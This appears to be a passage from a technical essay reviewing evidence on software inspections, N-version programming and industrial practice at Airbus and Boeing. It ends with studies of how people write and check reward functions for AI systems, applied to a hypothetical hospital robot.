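Michael Fagan developed the standard form of inspection at IBM in the 1970s. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes its six steps. A moderator checks that the document is ready and picks a team, usually of up to four people. The author explains the background to the team. Each member then studies the document alone and notes possible faults. At a meeting of no more than two hours, one member paraphrases the text aloud while the team looks for faults, leaving most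 discussion of solutions for later. The author then resolves every issue on the list. Finally, the moderator checks the corrections and decides whether the document needs another inspection.

*Experience with Fagan's Inspection Method* (Doolan, 1992) reports how long inspections took in a group at Shell that maintained software for processing seismic data. Panels of four to six people inspected eleven requirements specifications, about 500 pages in all, written in ordinary English. An inspector read five or six pages an hour alone, and the panel covered seven or eight pages an hour in the meeting. Including administration, an inspection took 2.2 hours of work per page and found two or three faults per page, so each fault took about an hour to find. If the robot's hundred requirements filled ten pages, inspecting them at this rate would take 22 hours of work.

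Doolan calculated that every hour of inspection saved nearly 30 hours of later work. That figure assumes that all the faults would otherwise have survived into the released software, where fixing a major one took a week's work. If only one in ten had survived, an hour of inspection would still have saved about three hours. But Porter, Siy and Votta argue that published studies often overstate the benefits of inspection and understate its drawbacks, especially the delay. For one release of AT&T's telephone switching software, they estimate that inspections lengthened development from 60 weeks to 70.

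The Shell figures also can't show how many faults the inspectors missed, because nobody knew how many there were.

### Nine teams inspecting the same document

Researchers can measure the share of faults that inspectors miss by giving them a document seeded with known faults. Johnny Martin and Wei-Tek Tsai used such inspections to study N-fold inspection, in which N teams independently inspect the same document and a moderator merges their lists. Martin and Tsai (1990), in *N-Fold Inspection*, concluded from a pilot study that the method was a cost-effective way to find faults in requirements. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, then gave nine teams a document seeded with a known number of faults. They confirmed that ordinary inspections found few of the faults and that several teams found more.

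A single team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine teams together found 77.8%, according to *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* (Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi). *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) gives the same figures, rounded. The document described a railway traffic control system. Kantorowitz and colleagues say that it was 22 pages long with 99 seeded faults, and that each team of three students had six hours. They attribute these details to the 1990 pilot, but the summary of the 1992 paper presents the seeded document as new.

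If each team misses 64.9% of the faults, independently of the other teams, all nine miss a given fault with probability 0.649⁹, or about 2%. The nine teams together actually missed 22% of the faults, about eleven times as many.

Kantorowitz and colleagues repeated the experiment in Israel with two shorter documents, one for a costume shop and one for a missile launcher. The last column below adds what independent teams would have found.

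| Document and readers | Found by one team | Found by all teams | Expected if teams were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control, advanced students, 9 teams | 35% | 78% | 98% |
| Costume shop, final-year students, 7 teams | 39% | 83% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, final-year students, 8 teams | 36% | 76% | 97% |
| Costume shop, beginners, 8 teams | 23% | 62% | 88% |
| Missile launcher, beginners, 7 teams | 20% | 59% | 79% |

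The shortfall is between 14 and 26 percentage points in every row. Differences in ability between the teams can't explain it. For a given average miss rate, independent teams of mixed ability would together find at least as many faults as equally good ones, because the strong teams lower the joint miss rate by more than the weak ones raise it. The likely explanation is that some faults are harder than others for everyone, which is the explanation Eckhardt and Lee gave for programmers. In one run with the costume shop document, all seven teams missed the same three of the eighteen faults, and no fault was found by every team.

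Skill mattered more than reading time. Final-year students who had 40 minutes to read the two-page costume shop document found about as many faults as those who had 20, but seven final-year teams found 83% of its faults while eight teams of beginners found 62%.

Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a model in which a given kind of inspector cannot find some faults, however many teams read the document. They estimated that final-year students could find at most about 80% of the faults, and beginners about 60%. But a fault that every team missed in one of these experiments may still be findable. If each team has a one in ten chance of spotting a fault, seven teams will all miss it 48% of the time. The model also predicts that nine teams would find 71% of the faults in the railway document, but they found 78%.

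A model without a ceiling can also fit both railway results. It assumes that each fault has its own chance of escaping a team and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Fitted to the 35% of faults found by one team and the 78% found by nine, the model gives a correlation of about 0.34 between two teams' misses and predicts that twenty teams would find 87%. The fit doesn't show that the model is right, because the model was chosen to match these two results. But with or without a ceiling, adding teams beyond nine would reveal few more faults.

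On this curve, four teams miss about 35% of the faults. If the hospital's four reviewers did no better than four of these teams, they would leave 3.5 of the author's ten errors, slightly more than the 3.25 left by comparing two drafts. The earlier calculation, which had the reviewers leave 2.5, may therefore have overestimated how many errors review catches. Professionals could well do better than students, as they did in a study that Kantorowitz and colleagues cite.

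### How shared blind spots stay hidden

Two teams' lists can overlap very little even if the teams tend to miss the same faults. On the same curve, if a document has 100 faults, two teams find 35 each, with 20 in common. Both teams miss 50 of the faults, but a second team still looks like a good way to find what the first missed, because each finds 15 that the other didn't.

This also affects capture-recapture, a method that estimates the number of remaining faults from the overlap between reviewers. It comes from counting animals, where researchers mark the ones they catch and see how many turn up in a second catch. In this example, the second team found 20 of the first team's 35 faults, or 57%. If it found the same share of all faults, the document would contain about 61. The hospital would think that 11 faults remained when there were 50.

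Mandala, Walia and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Kusumoto cost-metric to evaluate the cost effectiveness of software inspections*, used data from 73 inspectors to work out how many are needed to estimate the number of faults, from the overlap in their findings, to within 5% to 20% of the true number. A hospital with two reviewers should treat the estimate as a minimum. If the two reviewers' findings hardly overlap, many faults probably remain, but a large overlap is not good evidence that few remain.

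### Giving each reader a different task

Most inspectors read without a set method or use a checklist. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, point out that checklists often come from past faults, so inspectors may overlook kinds of fault that nobody has recorded. All the inspectors also check everything, so they have little reason to notice different things.

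In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili compared three ways of reading a requirements specification. They put 48 graduate students into teams of three, and each team inspected two specifications. Some readers had no set method, some had a checklist, and others had a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of faults. One scenario covered inconsistent data types, another safety properties, and a third ambiguous or missing information.

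According to the summary by Basili, Green and colleagues in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, readers with scenarios did about 35% better than the others, and concentrating on one class of faults didn't make them worse at finding the rest. Checklists were no better than having no method. If a team that finds 35% of the faults improved by the same proportion, it would find 47%, nearly as many as two ordinary teams on the N-fold curve. The two experiments used different documents, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a better method can provide much of the benefit of adding a second team.

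Later experiments had mixed results. Laitenberger and colleagues count five experiments on this technique, including the original. Three favoured it, one of them with professionals, but two with students did not confirm the advantage. The researchers who ran those two thought their students knew too little about the systems and had to learn too many new things at once. A meta-analysis pooling all five experiments still favoured scenarios, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain. In a separate experiment with another kind of scenario, students reading without a method found more faults, though differences in experience may have affected the result.

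Perspective-based reading assigns each reviewer the point of view of someone who will use the document, instead of a type of fault to look for. One reviewer reads as a developer and sketches a design, another reads as a user and writes a manual, and a third reads as a tester and writes a test for every requirement. The tester also asks, among other questions, whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result.

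For the robot, that question quickly leads to the conflict on the night ward. A test for "bring urgent medicine within ten minutes" needs a patient and a time of day. If the tester picks three in the morning, the rule about sleeping patients requires the opposite result.

Basili and colleagues tried the technique with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The developers first reviewed documents by their usual method, then learned the new technique and used it on other documents. They read alone, and the researchers combined their results into simulated teams with one reader for each perspective. These teams covered the documents significantly better than teams using the usual method. Some of the gain could have come from practice, since everyone used the new technique second. The researchers had rejected the reverse order because people who have learned a new procedure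 may keep using it when asked to go back to the old one.

Laitenberger and colleagues compared perspective-based reading with checklists in three studies involving 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Pairs using perspectives found more faults and spent less time on each. However, they were inspecting code, using perspectives designed for code. The evidence that giving reviewers different tasks helps with requirements is promising but less consistent.

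### Larger teams, second sessions and meetings

Boodoo and colleagues report that recommendations for the number of inspectors range from 2 to 12. The best-known test in industry, *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), followed 88 inspections over 18 months while developers at Lucent Technologies built a commercial compiler. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code one, two or four reviewers and one or two separate inspection sessions. When there were two sessions, the code's author sometimes had to repair the faults found in the first before the second began.

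None of these choices had a significant overall effect on how many faults the inspections found, but some combinations made the inspections take much longer. Laitenberger and colleagues summarise the team size results differently, reporting that two reviewers did about as well as four and that both did significantly better than one.

The N-fold experiments measured something different from the Lucent inspections, so their results don't necessarily contradict the finding that a second session adds little. In the N-fold experiments, every team read the same document with known faults, so the total number found could not fall as teams were added. The Lucent inspections covered different pieces of code with unknown numbers of faults, so the researchers had to compare faults found per thousand lines. By that measure, a good inspection of code with few faults would look bad.

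Small experiments can also miss real differences. Boodoo and colleagues simulated comparisons between teams of two and teams of four, based on the detection rates of 16 professionals. The simulated experiments detected the difference only 58% of the time with five teams of each size, and 96% of the time with ten of each, which requires 60 inspectors.

The value of meetings has been just as hard to settle. Fagan believed that inspectors found most faults in meetings. Watts Humphrey, a writer on software quality, put the share first found there at about 25%, while Votta found that it was only about 5% in a study of 50 design inspections. In the experiment with 48 students, teams first found a few faults in meetings, but these were offset by others that a reader had noted beforehand and the team never recorded.

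Fagan's rules prohibited discussion when the team met to record faults, but Doolan's group at Shell allowed some and found many additional faults that way. Some of the discussion was about the three-page document that set each project's scope. Nobody had inspected it, and the panels increasingly wanted to do so first. The hospital should likewise have its brief reviewed before the specification.

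Meetings also help to remove false alarms. Boodoo and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which groups that met took more effort than people working separately and were not shown to find more faults, but reported fewer false ones. False alarms can be very common. At Lucent, about 80% of the issues that reviewers noted before meeting turned out not to be true faults.

The earlier comparison between authors and reviewers included the work of resolving disagreements between drafts, but not the work of dealing with reviewers' false alarms. In the hospital example, errors make two drafts differ on an average of 13.5 requirements. If four reviewers found 7.5 real errors and four in five of their comments were false alarms, the hospital would have to consider about 37 comments. Many would take only a moment, and the Lucent figure comes from reviews of code, not requirements.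 Even so, the figure weakens the assumption that review avoids the work of settling differences.

### How many reviewers are worth paying for

The railway experiment provides an estimate of how many new faults each extra team finds. A team of three working for six hours uses 18 person-hours. The table's results for one and nine teams were measured, and those in between come from the fitted curve. The last column divides 18 person-hours by the number of new faults the last team finds, assuming the document had 99 faults.

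| Teams | Faults found | Hours per new fault for the last team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 59% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 69% | 4.4 |
| 9 | 78% | 11 |

The ninth team spends about twenty times as long on each new fault as the first team does. A ninth review would still be worthwhile if each fault took a week to fix later, as at Shell. But if the document had ten faults instead of 99 and took just as long to read, the ninth team would need about 110 hours to find each new fault.

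Biffl and Halling (2003), in *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams*, studied teams whose members never meet. The cost per fault found by the last inspector rose more than proportionally with effort. A mix of reading techniques was considerably more effective than the best single technique at every level of effort. Above a certain team size, choosing the right mix mattered more than adding an inspector. In a separate worked example by Biffl and Halling, a manager assigns four reviewers to a requirements document, one with a checklist and three with different perspectives, and holds no meeting.

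Boodoo and colleagues looked for the most economical team size for inspecting software designs. Sixteen professionals separately read an 18-page design with 19 seeded faults. The researchers combined their results into every possible team of two to fifteen and calculated what share of the cost of finding faults later each team would save. The best team size grew as later repairs became more expensive and shrank when members had to attend a meeting. If handling a fault later cost at least 13 times as much as an individual inspector spent finding one, the best team was the largest they tried, fifteen people. Two-person teams were far from the best even under modest assumptions.

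Costs on that scale are not unusual. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks* lists companies where fixing a fault cost 6 to 34 times as much during testing as during inspection, although this is not quite the same ratio.

These calculations assume that inspection finds faults that testing would find anyway, but for less money. This is doubtful for the robot's objective, because a tester who uses the specification as the standard will pass a robot that follows it and waits outside the ward. An error that no later check will catch justifies more review than one that testing would find. The extra money should still go first to reviewers who read the document in different ways.

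### Faults that are not on the page

A contradiction leaves evidence in the text. The costume shop document asked for a list of customers active over the past three years but also said the shop would delete customer data after two. A careful reader can find this fault without knowing anything about costumes. An omission leaves no such evidence, and Laitenberger and colleagues note that a requirements document often gets more inspectors because it has no earlier specification to be checked against.

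Kantorowitz and colleagues' list of the faults in the costume shop document helps show what readers miss. If the paper numbers the faults consistently, six of the seven teams in one run noticed the contradiction about customer data. Four of the five faults found by the most teams were contradictions, which would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. All three faults that no team found were omissions. For example, the document left out what information an invoice should contain.

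This is only one run with seven teams, and the evidence is less clear than it looks. Eleven of the eighteen faults were omissions, so the three undetected ones would all be omissions about one time in five by chance. Five teams also noticed that the document didn't specify what information an order should contain, which is almost the same omission as the one about invoices. Some of the supposed omissions are also debatable. One undetected fault was that the document defined no online help, but a reader might reasonably have thought the shop didn't need any.

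Instructions about what to look for make a large difference to what reviewers find. In another run, the instructor forgot to tell students to look for missing information and functions, and they found only a few such faults. Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded the run for this reason, but it may be the most useful one for the hospital. The students evidently could find omissions when asked to, but otherwise mostly accepted the text as complete.

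A second author might do better still, because someone starting from a blank page has to decide what the robot should do at night, while a reader of a finished draft can follow its outline. Some indirect evidence supports this idea. Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues write that people often report finding omissions, conflicts and ambiguities when they translate informal requirements into a formal language, although there is little quantitative data on this. NASA's programming teams, who had to build something from their specification, also raised many questions about it. Perspective-based reading relies on the same principle, since reviewers who have to write a test or a manual do part of an author's work.

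But the first author also started from a blank page and still omitted the requirement. A second author with the same brief may omit it too, especially when most of the effort goes into wording a hundred ordinary requirements. The N-fold and reading experiments can't settle the question because all their participants received a finished document. A direct test would give two groups the same brief and number of hours. One group would write specifications and the other would review a draft with known omissions, and the researchers would count how many of those omissions each group noticed.

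Without such an experiment, we can still calculate how large the authors' advantage would have to be to justify their cost. In the hospital example, a second author gets a hard requirement right 45% of the time and costs as much as four reviewers, including the work of resolving disagreements. Four reviewers have the same chance of catching the error if each notices it about 14% of the time. The earlier calculation assumed 20%, which favours the reviewers. A second author is the better way to find omissions if each reviewer who is not looking for them notices fewer than one in seven.

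## Costs and decisions recorded in industry

The calculations for the hospital used the same cost for a second specification as for the first. But a second program usually costs less, because the teams can share part of the work. Sharing work also means that several teams can pick up the same mistake.

### What a second and third version cost

In *Definition and Analysis of Hardware- and Software-Fault-Tolerant Architectures*, Laprie, Arlat and colleagues (1990) split the cost of a program into phases and estimated how much extra versions add to each. The requirements and the specification cost about the same however many versions follow, because all the teams use them. Each version needs its own design and code. Testing costs rise with each version, but less than proportionally, because the teams can share test equipment and comparing the versions' outputs saves some of the work of finding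 the right answers. Extra versions also add the cost of building a voter and making every version produce results that the voter can compare.

| Arrangement | Cost if one ordinary program costs 1 | Average | Average per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions, the second taking over when a check rejects the first one's result | 1.33 to 2.17 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Three versions that vote | 1.78 to 2.71 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

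At the top of the first range, two versions cost more than two separate programs, because the extra machinery costs more than is saved. But on average, the second version adds only 75% to the cost.

Sha's calculation therefore seems too pessimistic about three versions, since it gave each only a third of the money. If three versions cost 2.25 times as much as one, each can have 44% of the effort for a single program. By Sha's formula, three versions that fail independently are then the better choice when the single program's chance of failure is below about 8%, rather than 4%. The correlation that would cancel the advantage rises from a third to about 0.44.

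The hospital can't count on the same discount, because the model's saving comes partly from paying for the specification only once, and the hospital wants to duplicate the specification. The hospital could get its own discount by having one person interview the doctors and nurses for both authors. If this cut the second author's price by a quarter, the saving would pay for half a reviewer's work, enough to find about 0.4 errors in the combined draft from the earlier example. But if the interviewer forgot to ask about nights, both drafts would have the same gap. If sharing the interviews caused one such gap in every two specifications, the hospital would lose more than it gained.

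### Four companies and one specification

Averages hide large differences between teams. Simula Research Laboratory in Norway wanted a web-based system to track its software engineering studies and sent the same requirement specification to 81 consultancies. Thirty-five bid, and four built the system independently. In *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus followed the work from bids to finished systems. They kept team size, developer skill and technology as similar as they could.

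The reproducibility of each result was its average divided by its standard deviation, so a high value means that the companies' results were close together. For example, prices of 10, 20, 40 and 50 have an average of 30 and a standard deviation of about 18, so their reproducibility is 1.6.

Price, planned schedule, schedule overrun, and the systems' reliability and maintainability all had low reproducibility. Only the time taken and the systems' usability had high reproducibility.

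Anda and colleagues chose the four companies because their bids differed in price, schedule and planned process. This probably made the outcomes vary more than they would have in a random sample. The outcomes also matched what the researchers had expected, based partly on software engineering folklore, so a careful buyer could have predicted some of the differences.

Even so, the study casts doubt on any single cost multiplier for a second version. When prices for the same job vary this much, the choice of supplier can matter more than the discount for shared work. The quality results also support buying a second version as insurance, because a buyer who judged the four systems by delivery time and ease of use would have had little warning that some were much less reliable than others.

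However, a wide spread in reliability doesn't show whether the teams made the same mistakes. Four teams could get very different numbers of requirements wrong and still all get the hardest one wrong.

### Two programs at Airbus

Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp describe how identical programs failed on the Ariane 5 rocket, which had two navigation units with the same hardware and software. The active unit shut down when a number grew too large for the software to handle. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

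Airbus uses different programs in its fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers instead of cables carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, 1999) reports that Airbus engineers write one version in a specialised language for specifying control systems, and a code generator produces the program from it. Programmers develop the other version conventionally.

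A faulty generator could spoil everything it produces, while a programmer might misread one passage. Neither route protects against a wrong requirement if both versions start from the same requirements.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, says the company's flight controls must not send out erroneous signals and must also remain available. These aims can conflict, because a computer that shuts down at the first sign of trouble sends fewer wrong signals but is unavailable more often. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), Airbus designed each of the A320's computers to shut down harmlessly after a serious failure, with enough others on board to carry on.

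That protection is weaker if the computers fail together. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 landing in 2020 in which all three primary flight computers failed almost simultaneously. The fault had not appeared in 8.7 million earlier flights.

### One program at Boeing

The 777, which entered service in 1995, was Boeing's first fully fly-by-wire airliner. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes how its three primary flight computers check one another. Each computer contains three computing lanes, and all nine lanes calculate the same commands. Two lanes in a computer can declare the third faulty. The three computers also compare their results, and each passes on the middle value.

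Boeing also originally planned to use different programs on the three computers. The Seattle Times reports that three teams at GEC-Avionics, the British supplier, began writing separate code. According to a source close to the company, the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specifications. This slowed the work until Boeing chose to have one team write a single program for all three.

Keith Hill, who had been chief engineer for the 777's embedded software, described how the software was planned in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* (Hill, 1997). The original plan was to write the source code in three languages. After "extended study and much discussion", Boeing decided on one program in Ada, compiled for three different microprocessors. Hill wrote that each approach had recognised advantages and disadvantages, but didn't explain which of them decided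 the matter.

The accounts are compatible, since the delays could have prompted the study. Neither is ideal evidence. The newspaper relied on one anonymous source, and Boeing declined to be interviewed. Hill was defending his own department's decision. He accused the reporter of bias and misinformation but did not specifically dispute the story about the teams' questions.

In explaining why Boeing gave up on separate teams, the newspaper mentions only delay, and Hill mentions only the relative merits of the two designs. Salako and Strigini's model shows that answers from a common source can spread a mistake. But neither account says that Boeing made its decision because its answers were making the teams' programs too alike, so that explanation is a guess.

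Delay is also not a clear argument against having several teams, because a single team would have needed many of the same clarifications if the specification was unclear. Dropping two teams leaves fewer people to ask questions without fixing the unclear passages. In the NASA experiment, the teams' many questions were one of the benefits of having extra readers.

Hill wrote that the timing of Boeing's decision raised its short-term costs. Boeing might still have expected to save money later, since a change to three programs has to be made and tested three times. Pehrson, who managed embedded software engineering at Boeing, writes in *Software Development for the Boeing 777* that a common language allows the use of development tools that would be difficult or impossible to provide for several languages. He found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it.

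Boeing kept some diversity. Bartley calls the nine channels identical, but Hill reports that the same program runs on three kinds of processor. This can protect against a fault in one processor or its compiler, though a mistake in the Ada program reaches every channel.

The aircraft also has simpler control systems. If the primary computers fail, the pilot's commands can go directly to mainly analogue electronic units that move the control surfaces. Mechanical cables still operate two of the wing spoiler panels and provide an alternative control for the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. This resembles Sha's proposal to back up a complex program with something much simpler.

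### How Boeing checked its specifications

The Boeing 777 had 79 systems from suppliers around the world, and Boeing's specifications for them ranged from about 100 pages to more than 10,000. Pehrson describes how the company tried to find errors in the requirements before the suppliers delivered the systems.

One check worked much like a comparison of drafts. A database described more than 40,000 digital data items and 3,000 analogue signals that passed between systems, and a tool compared the supplying system's definition of each with the receiving system's. The tool found more than 50,000 discrepancies in the first two months. Boeing made them a high priority and cut the number to 3,000 within two months.

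That is roughly 1,100 discrepancies resolved per working day, so most must have been trivial or easy to correct in batches. This precedent is encouraging for the hospital, where the cost of resolving disagreements can determine whether a second author is worth paying for. But a mismatch in a signal's units or format is much easier to settle than a disagreement about whether a robot may wake a patient. The check also covered only the places where two systems met, and it could not detect a definition that both sides had wrong.

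Boeing also analysed its specifications by hand in three stages. Engineers first reviewed what each system had to do in normal and abnormal conditions. For selected systems, they then checked whether everyone who used a piece of data was using it correctly. Finally, they checked that the aircraft as a whole would properly perform each important function that required several systems, even after a failure. *777 flight controls validation process* (Buus, McLees and colleagues, 1997) describes work to ensure that the requirements for the flight controls were correct and complete.

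*Testing Boeing's 777*, an April 1995 article by Mark Lapin, puts the cost of the laboratory where Boeing tested the systems together at $139 million for the site and building, plus about $250 million for test equipment. The laboratory served the whole aircraft, so its cost can't be compared directly with that of two more flight-control programs.

Some errors still reached the test flights. The Seattle Times reports that on several early flights the rudder appeared to have moved about two degrees further than the flight computers had commanded. The computers treated this as a failure and shut down all rudder control. According to a source on the 777 program, the programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex when the rudder moved. They fixed the problem by widening the range of acceptable signals.

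Three separate programs would have prevented the shutdown only if at least two teams had allowed for the flexing. If all three had received the same limit from Boeing, they would probably all have made the same mistake. A second specification might have helped if its author had asked the engineers who designed the tail. For the hospital, too, whom a second author talks to may matter more than whether that author works alone.

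### Too few failures to compare

Hatton cited the opposite choices at Airbus and Boeing as a sign that aviation was divided. Serious software failures are far too rare for the two companies' safety records to settle the argument.

The A330's three computers first failed after 8.7 million flights. If such failures occur at a constant rate, this is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere between one in 2.4 million flights and one in 340 million. If one policy produced twice as many serious failures as the other, investigators would need about 70 such failures across two equally busy fleets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the worse fleet had one failure per ten million flights, each fleet would have to make nearly 500 million flights.

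Even then, the difference might have another cause. Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in their computers, controls and backup systems as well as in the number of programs they run. The four Norwegian systems varied greatly in reliability even though the researchers had matched the teams as closely as they could. With only one manufacturer on each side, nobody could separate the effect of the policy from ordinary differences between manufacturers.

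Popov and colleagues argue that diversity may have been a reasonable precaution even if every version turns out to be flawless, because developers use it in case their programs contain faults. They are answering an argument sometimes made against diversity, that a company might as well drop it and save the money if it has never prevented an accident. The same reasoning applies to a single program with a clean record. Its developers may have removed every dangerous fault, or the aircraft may not yet have met the conditions that would trigger one.

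Certification doesn't show which approach is better either. Mike DeWalt, the national software expert at the US Federal Aviation Administration, told The Seattle Times that he could not say the 777's software was safe, only that its development had followed the agency's procedures.

The industrial record is better evidence about costs and motives. Companies have paid for more than one program in commercial products, and Boeing abandoned a plan to do so even though dropping it raised short-term costs. But companies publicise their successes more readily than their doubts, and Hill's short account shows how little outsiders may learn about the reasons for a decision.

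### Programs duplicated more often than specifications

Most of the industrial examples involve different programs rather than different specifications. Besides Airbus, Popov and colleagues mention a railway signalling system that uses C in one channel and assembly language in the other. This can help against coding mistakes but not against a wrong signalling rule.

In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a study for the British nuclear industry, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) considered which differences between versions are worth paying for. They reported a general opinion that the most threatening mistakes arise early, in the requirements and the high-level design, and that good defences already exist against later ones. On this view, varying the early stages of a project is more useful than varying the programming language, and they broadly agreed.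 Two teams with different overall designs will also probably write different code, but two teams using different languages can still share a design mistake.

The same point came up in an exchange between engineers about machine-written programs. One suggested that language models had shifted the problem of correctness from the code to the specification by making extra versions affordable. Tockey (2026) replied in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* that the problem had always been in the specification.

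Companies nevertheless have reasons to vary only the program and keep a single specification. Littlewood and Strigini warn that differences introduced early in development can be more expensive and harder to apply correctly. Specifications that are not equivalent also make voting unreliable, though this matters less to the hospital, which doesn't have to use voting on its drafts.

The ELEKTRA railway signalling system is closer to what the hospital might want. Popov and colleagues describe a conventional main program that runs beside a second channel, which monitors safety using a set of rules. These rules are much like the short list of prohibitions that a second author could write for the robot.

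Littlewood and Strigini found no statistical evidence for ranking such measures. An expensive experiment could show that one of them worked for a particular system, but it might not work for the next. They recommend adopting every measure that looks useful, costs little and has no obvious side effects, starting with separate teams. For the hospital, one such measure would be to send the first author to the day staff and the second to the night nurses. This need not cost more than sending both to the same manager, and it would give the second author a better chance of hearing about the sleeping patients.

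## Studies of people writing and checking objectives for AI systems

No published experiment appears to have compared several independently written objectives for an AI system with one reviewed objective produced using the same resources. But researchers have measured parts of that comparison separately, including how often people write a wrong objective, how often they fail to notice that an objective is wrong, and what happens when a machine combines several objectives.

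### How often experts write the wrong reward

A reward function scores what a system does, and training makes the system maximise its score. Designers usually write one by trial and error, changing its numbers until the trained system behaves well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that, in published work on self-driving cars, all eight teams who described their process had worked this way. Only one of ten publications fully stated the learning problem, so an outside reviewer could not have checked the other nine from their text alone.

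Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour each to write a reward for a small simulated task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and gets thirsty at random about once in ten steps. Its job is to spend as little time hungry as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

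One correct answer is to give a point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from that reward. But 97% of the participants tried to guide the agent with a more elaborate one, and 53% submitted a reward that encoded the wrong behaviour. One of them reasoned that having neither hunger nor thirst was best and should earn 1, having both was worst and should earn −1, and the other two states belonged in between, with 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, because it keeps collecting points there and would risk getting thirsty on the way to the food.

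The mistake is to rate each situation by how good it is and forget that the agent adds up points over time. Of the participants, 83% rated situations this way and only 30% mentioned accumulation. One who mentioned it said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", yet chose a reward function that included one. An author at the hospital could make the same mistake by giving the robot a point for every minute that a ward stays quiet. The robot might then earn more by waiting outside than by delivering the antibiotic.

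The rewards also tended to fail in the same layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. If the two layouts count as two requirements of equal weight, Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an error correlation of about 0.15 from this difference in difficulty alone. In the harder layout, a majority of three randomly chosen authors would be wrong 55% of the time, slightly more often than a single author. All three would be wrong only about 15% of the time, so comparing their rewards could help much more than voting if someone can recognise the right one.

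A reviewer who thinks the same way might well approve the reward that keeps the agent at the water. Booth and colleagues found the errors by calculating the best policy under each reward for every placement of food and water. A hospital that can simulate its wards should run a similar check before it pays anyone to review the reward values.

### One designer, several environments

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If the reward was written for daytime corridors, the robot would learn little from it about how to act in a ward where patients are asleep, and should be careful there.

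Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used this idea to split up the designer's work. Normally a designer looks for one reward that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program infers a common reward from all of them:

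P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ̃ₙ | θ, Mₙ)

Here θ is the true reward, M₁ to Mₙ are the environments, and θ̃₁ to θ̃ₙ are the rewards that the designer wrote for them. Each factor on the right is larger when the reward written for that environment leads to behaviour that scores highly under the true reward. The program therefore looks for a reward that gives a high score to the robot's behaviour in all the environments, even if the designer's numbers differ between them.

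Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Each participant used both methods, setting the weights with sliders. Writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average. In new environments, the combined reward led to 70% less regret, the true reward that the robot loses by not behaving ideally.

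Part of the improvement in quality could have come from the inference rather than from dividing the task, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the single joint reward. The joint reward improved, but the separate rewards still did better. In further tests over a wider range of environments, the method reduced time by 26% and regret by 44%, which were smaller reductions than before. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, the designer had to weigh them all each time and gained little.

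The same person wrote all the rewards, so the experiments show the benefit of dividing a task, not of having independent authors. Yet the formula multiplies the factors as if each reward were an independent observation. If a designer undervalues quiet in every environment, the program will count that misjudgement several times. In the simple case of averaging five estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is only as precise as that of 2.5 independent estimates. The robot would be overconfident and less likely to ask.

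The participants also never had to decide what the robot should do. Ratner and colleagues showed them the desired path and asked for a reward that would produce it, because they wanted everyone to aim at the same behaviour. The person writing the hospital's specification also has to work out the right behaviour, and could leave the night ward off the list of environments.

Dividing the task is still worth trying under either policy, and it could affect the choice between them. If writing by situation halved the price of a draft, a second author in the hospital example would cost as much as three reviewers instead of four, and review would lose its small advantage.

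### When two rewards conflict

Multiplying evidence in this way works badly when two rewards firmly contradict each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One method of learning her preferences assigns very high probability to her wanting toast, and another to her wanting cake. Every possible reward is then very unlikely under at least one method, and the combined result is probably meaningless.

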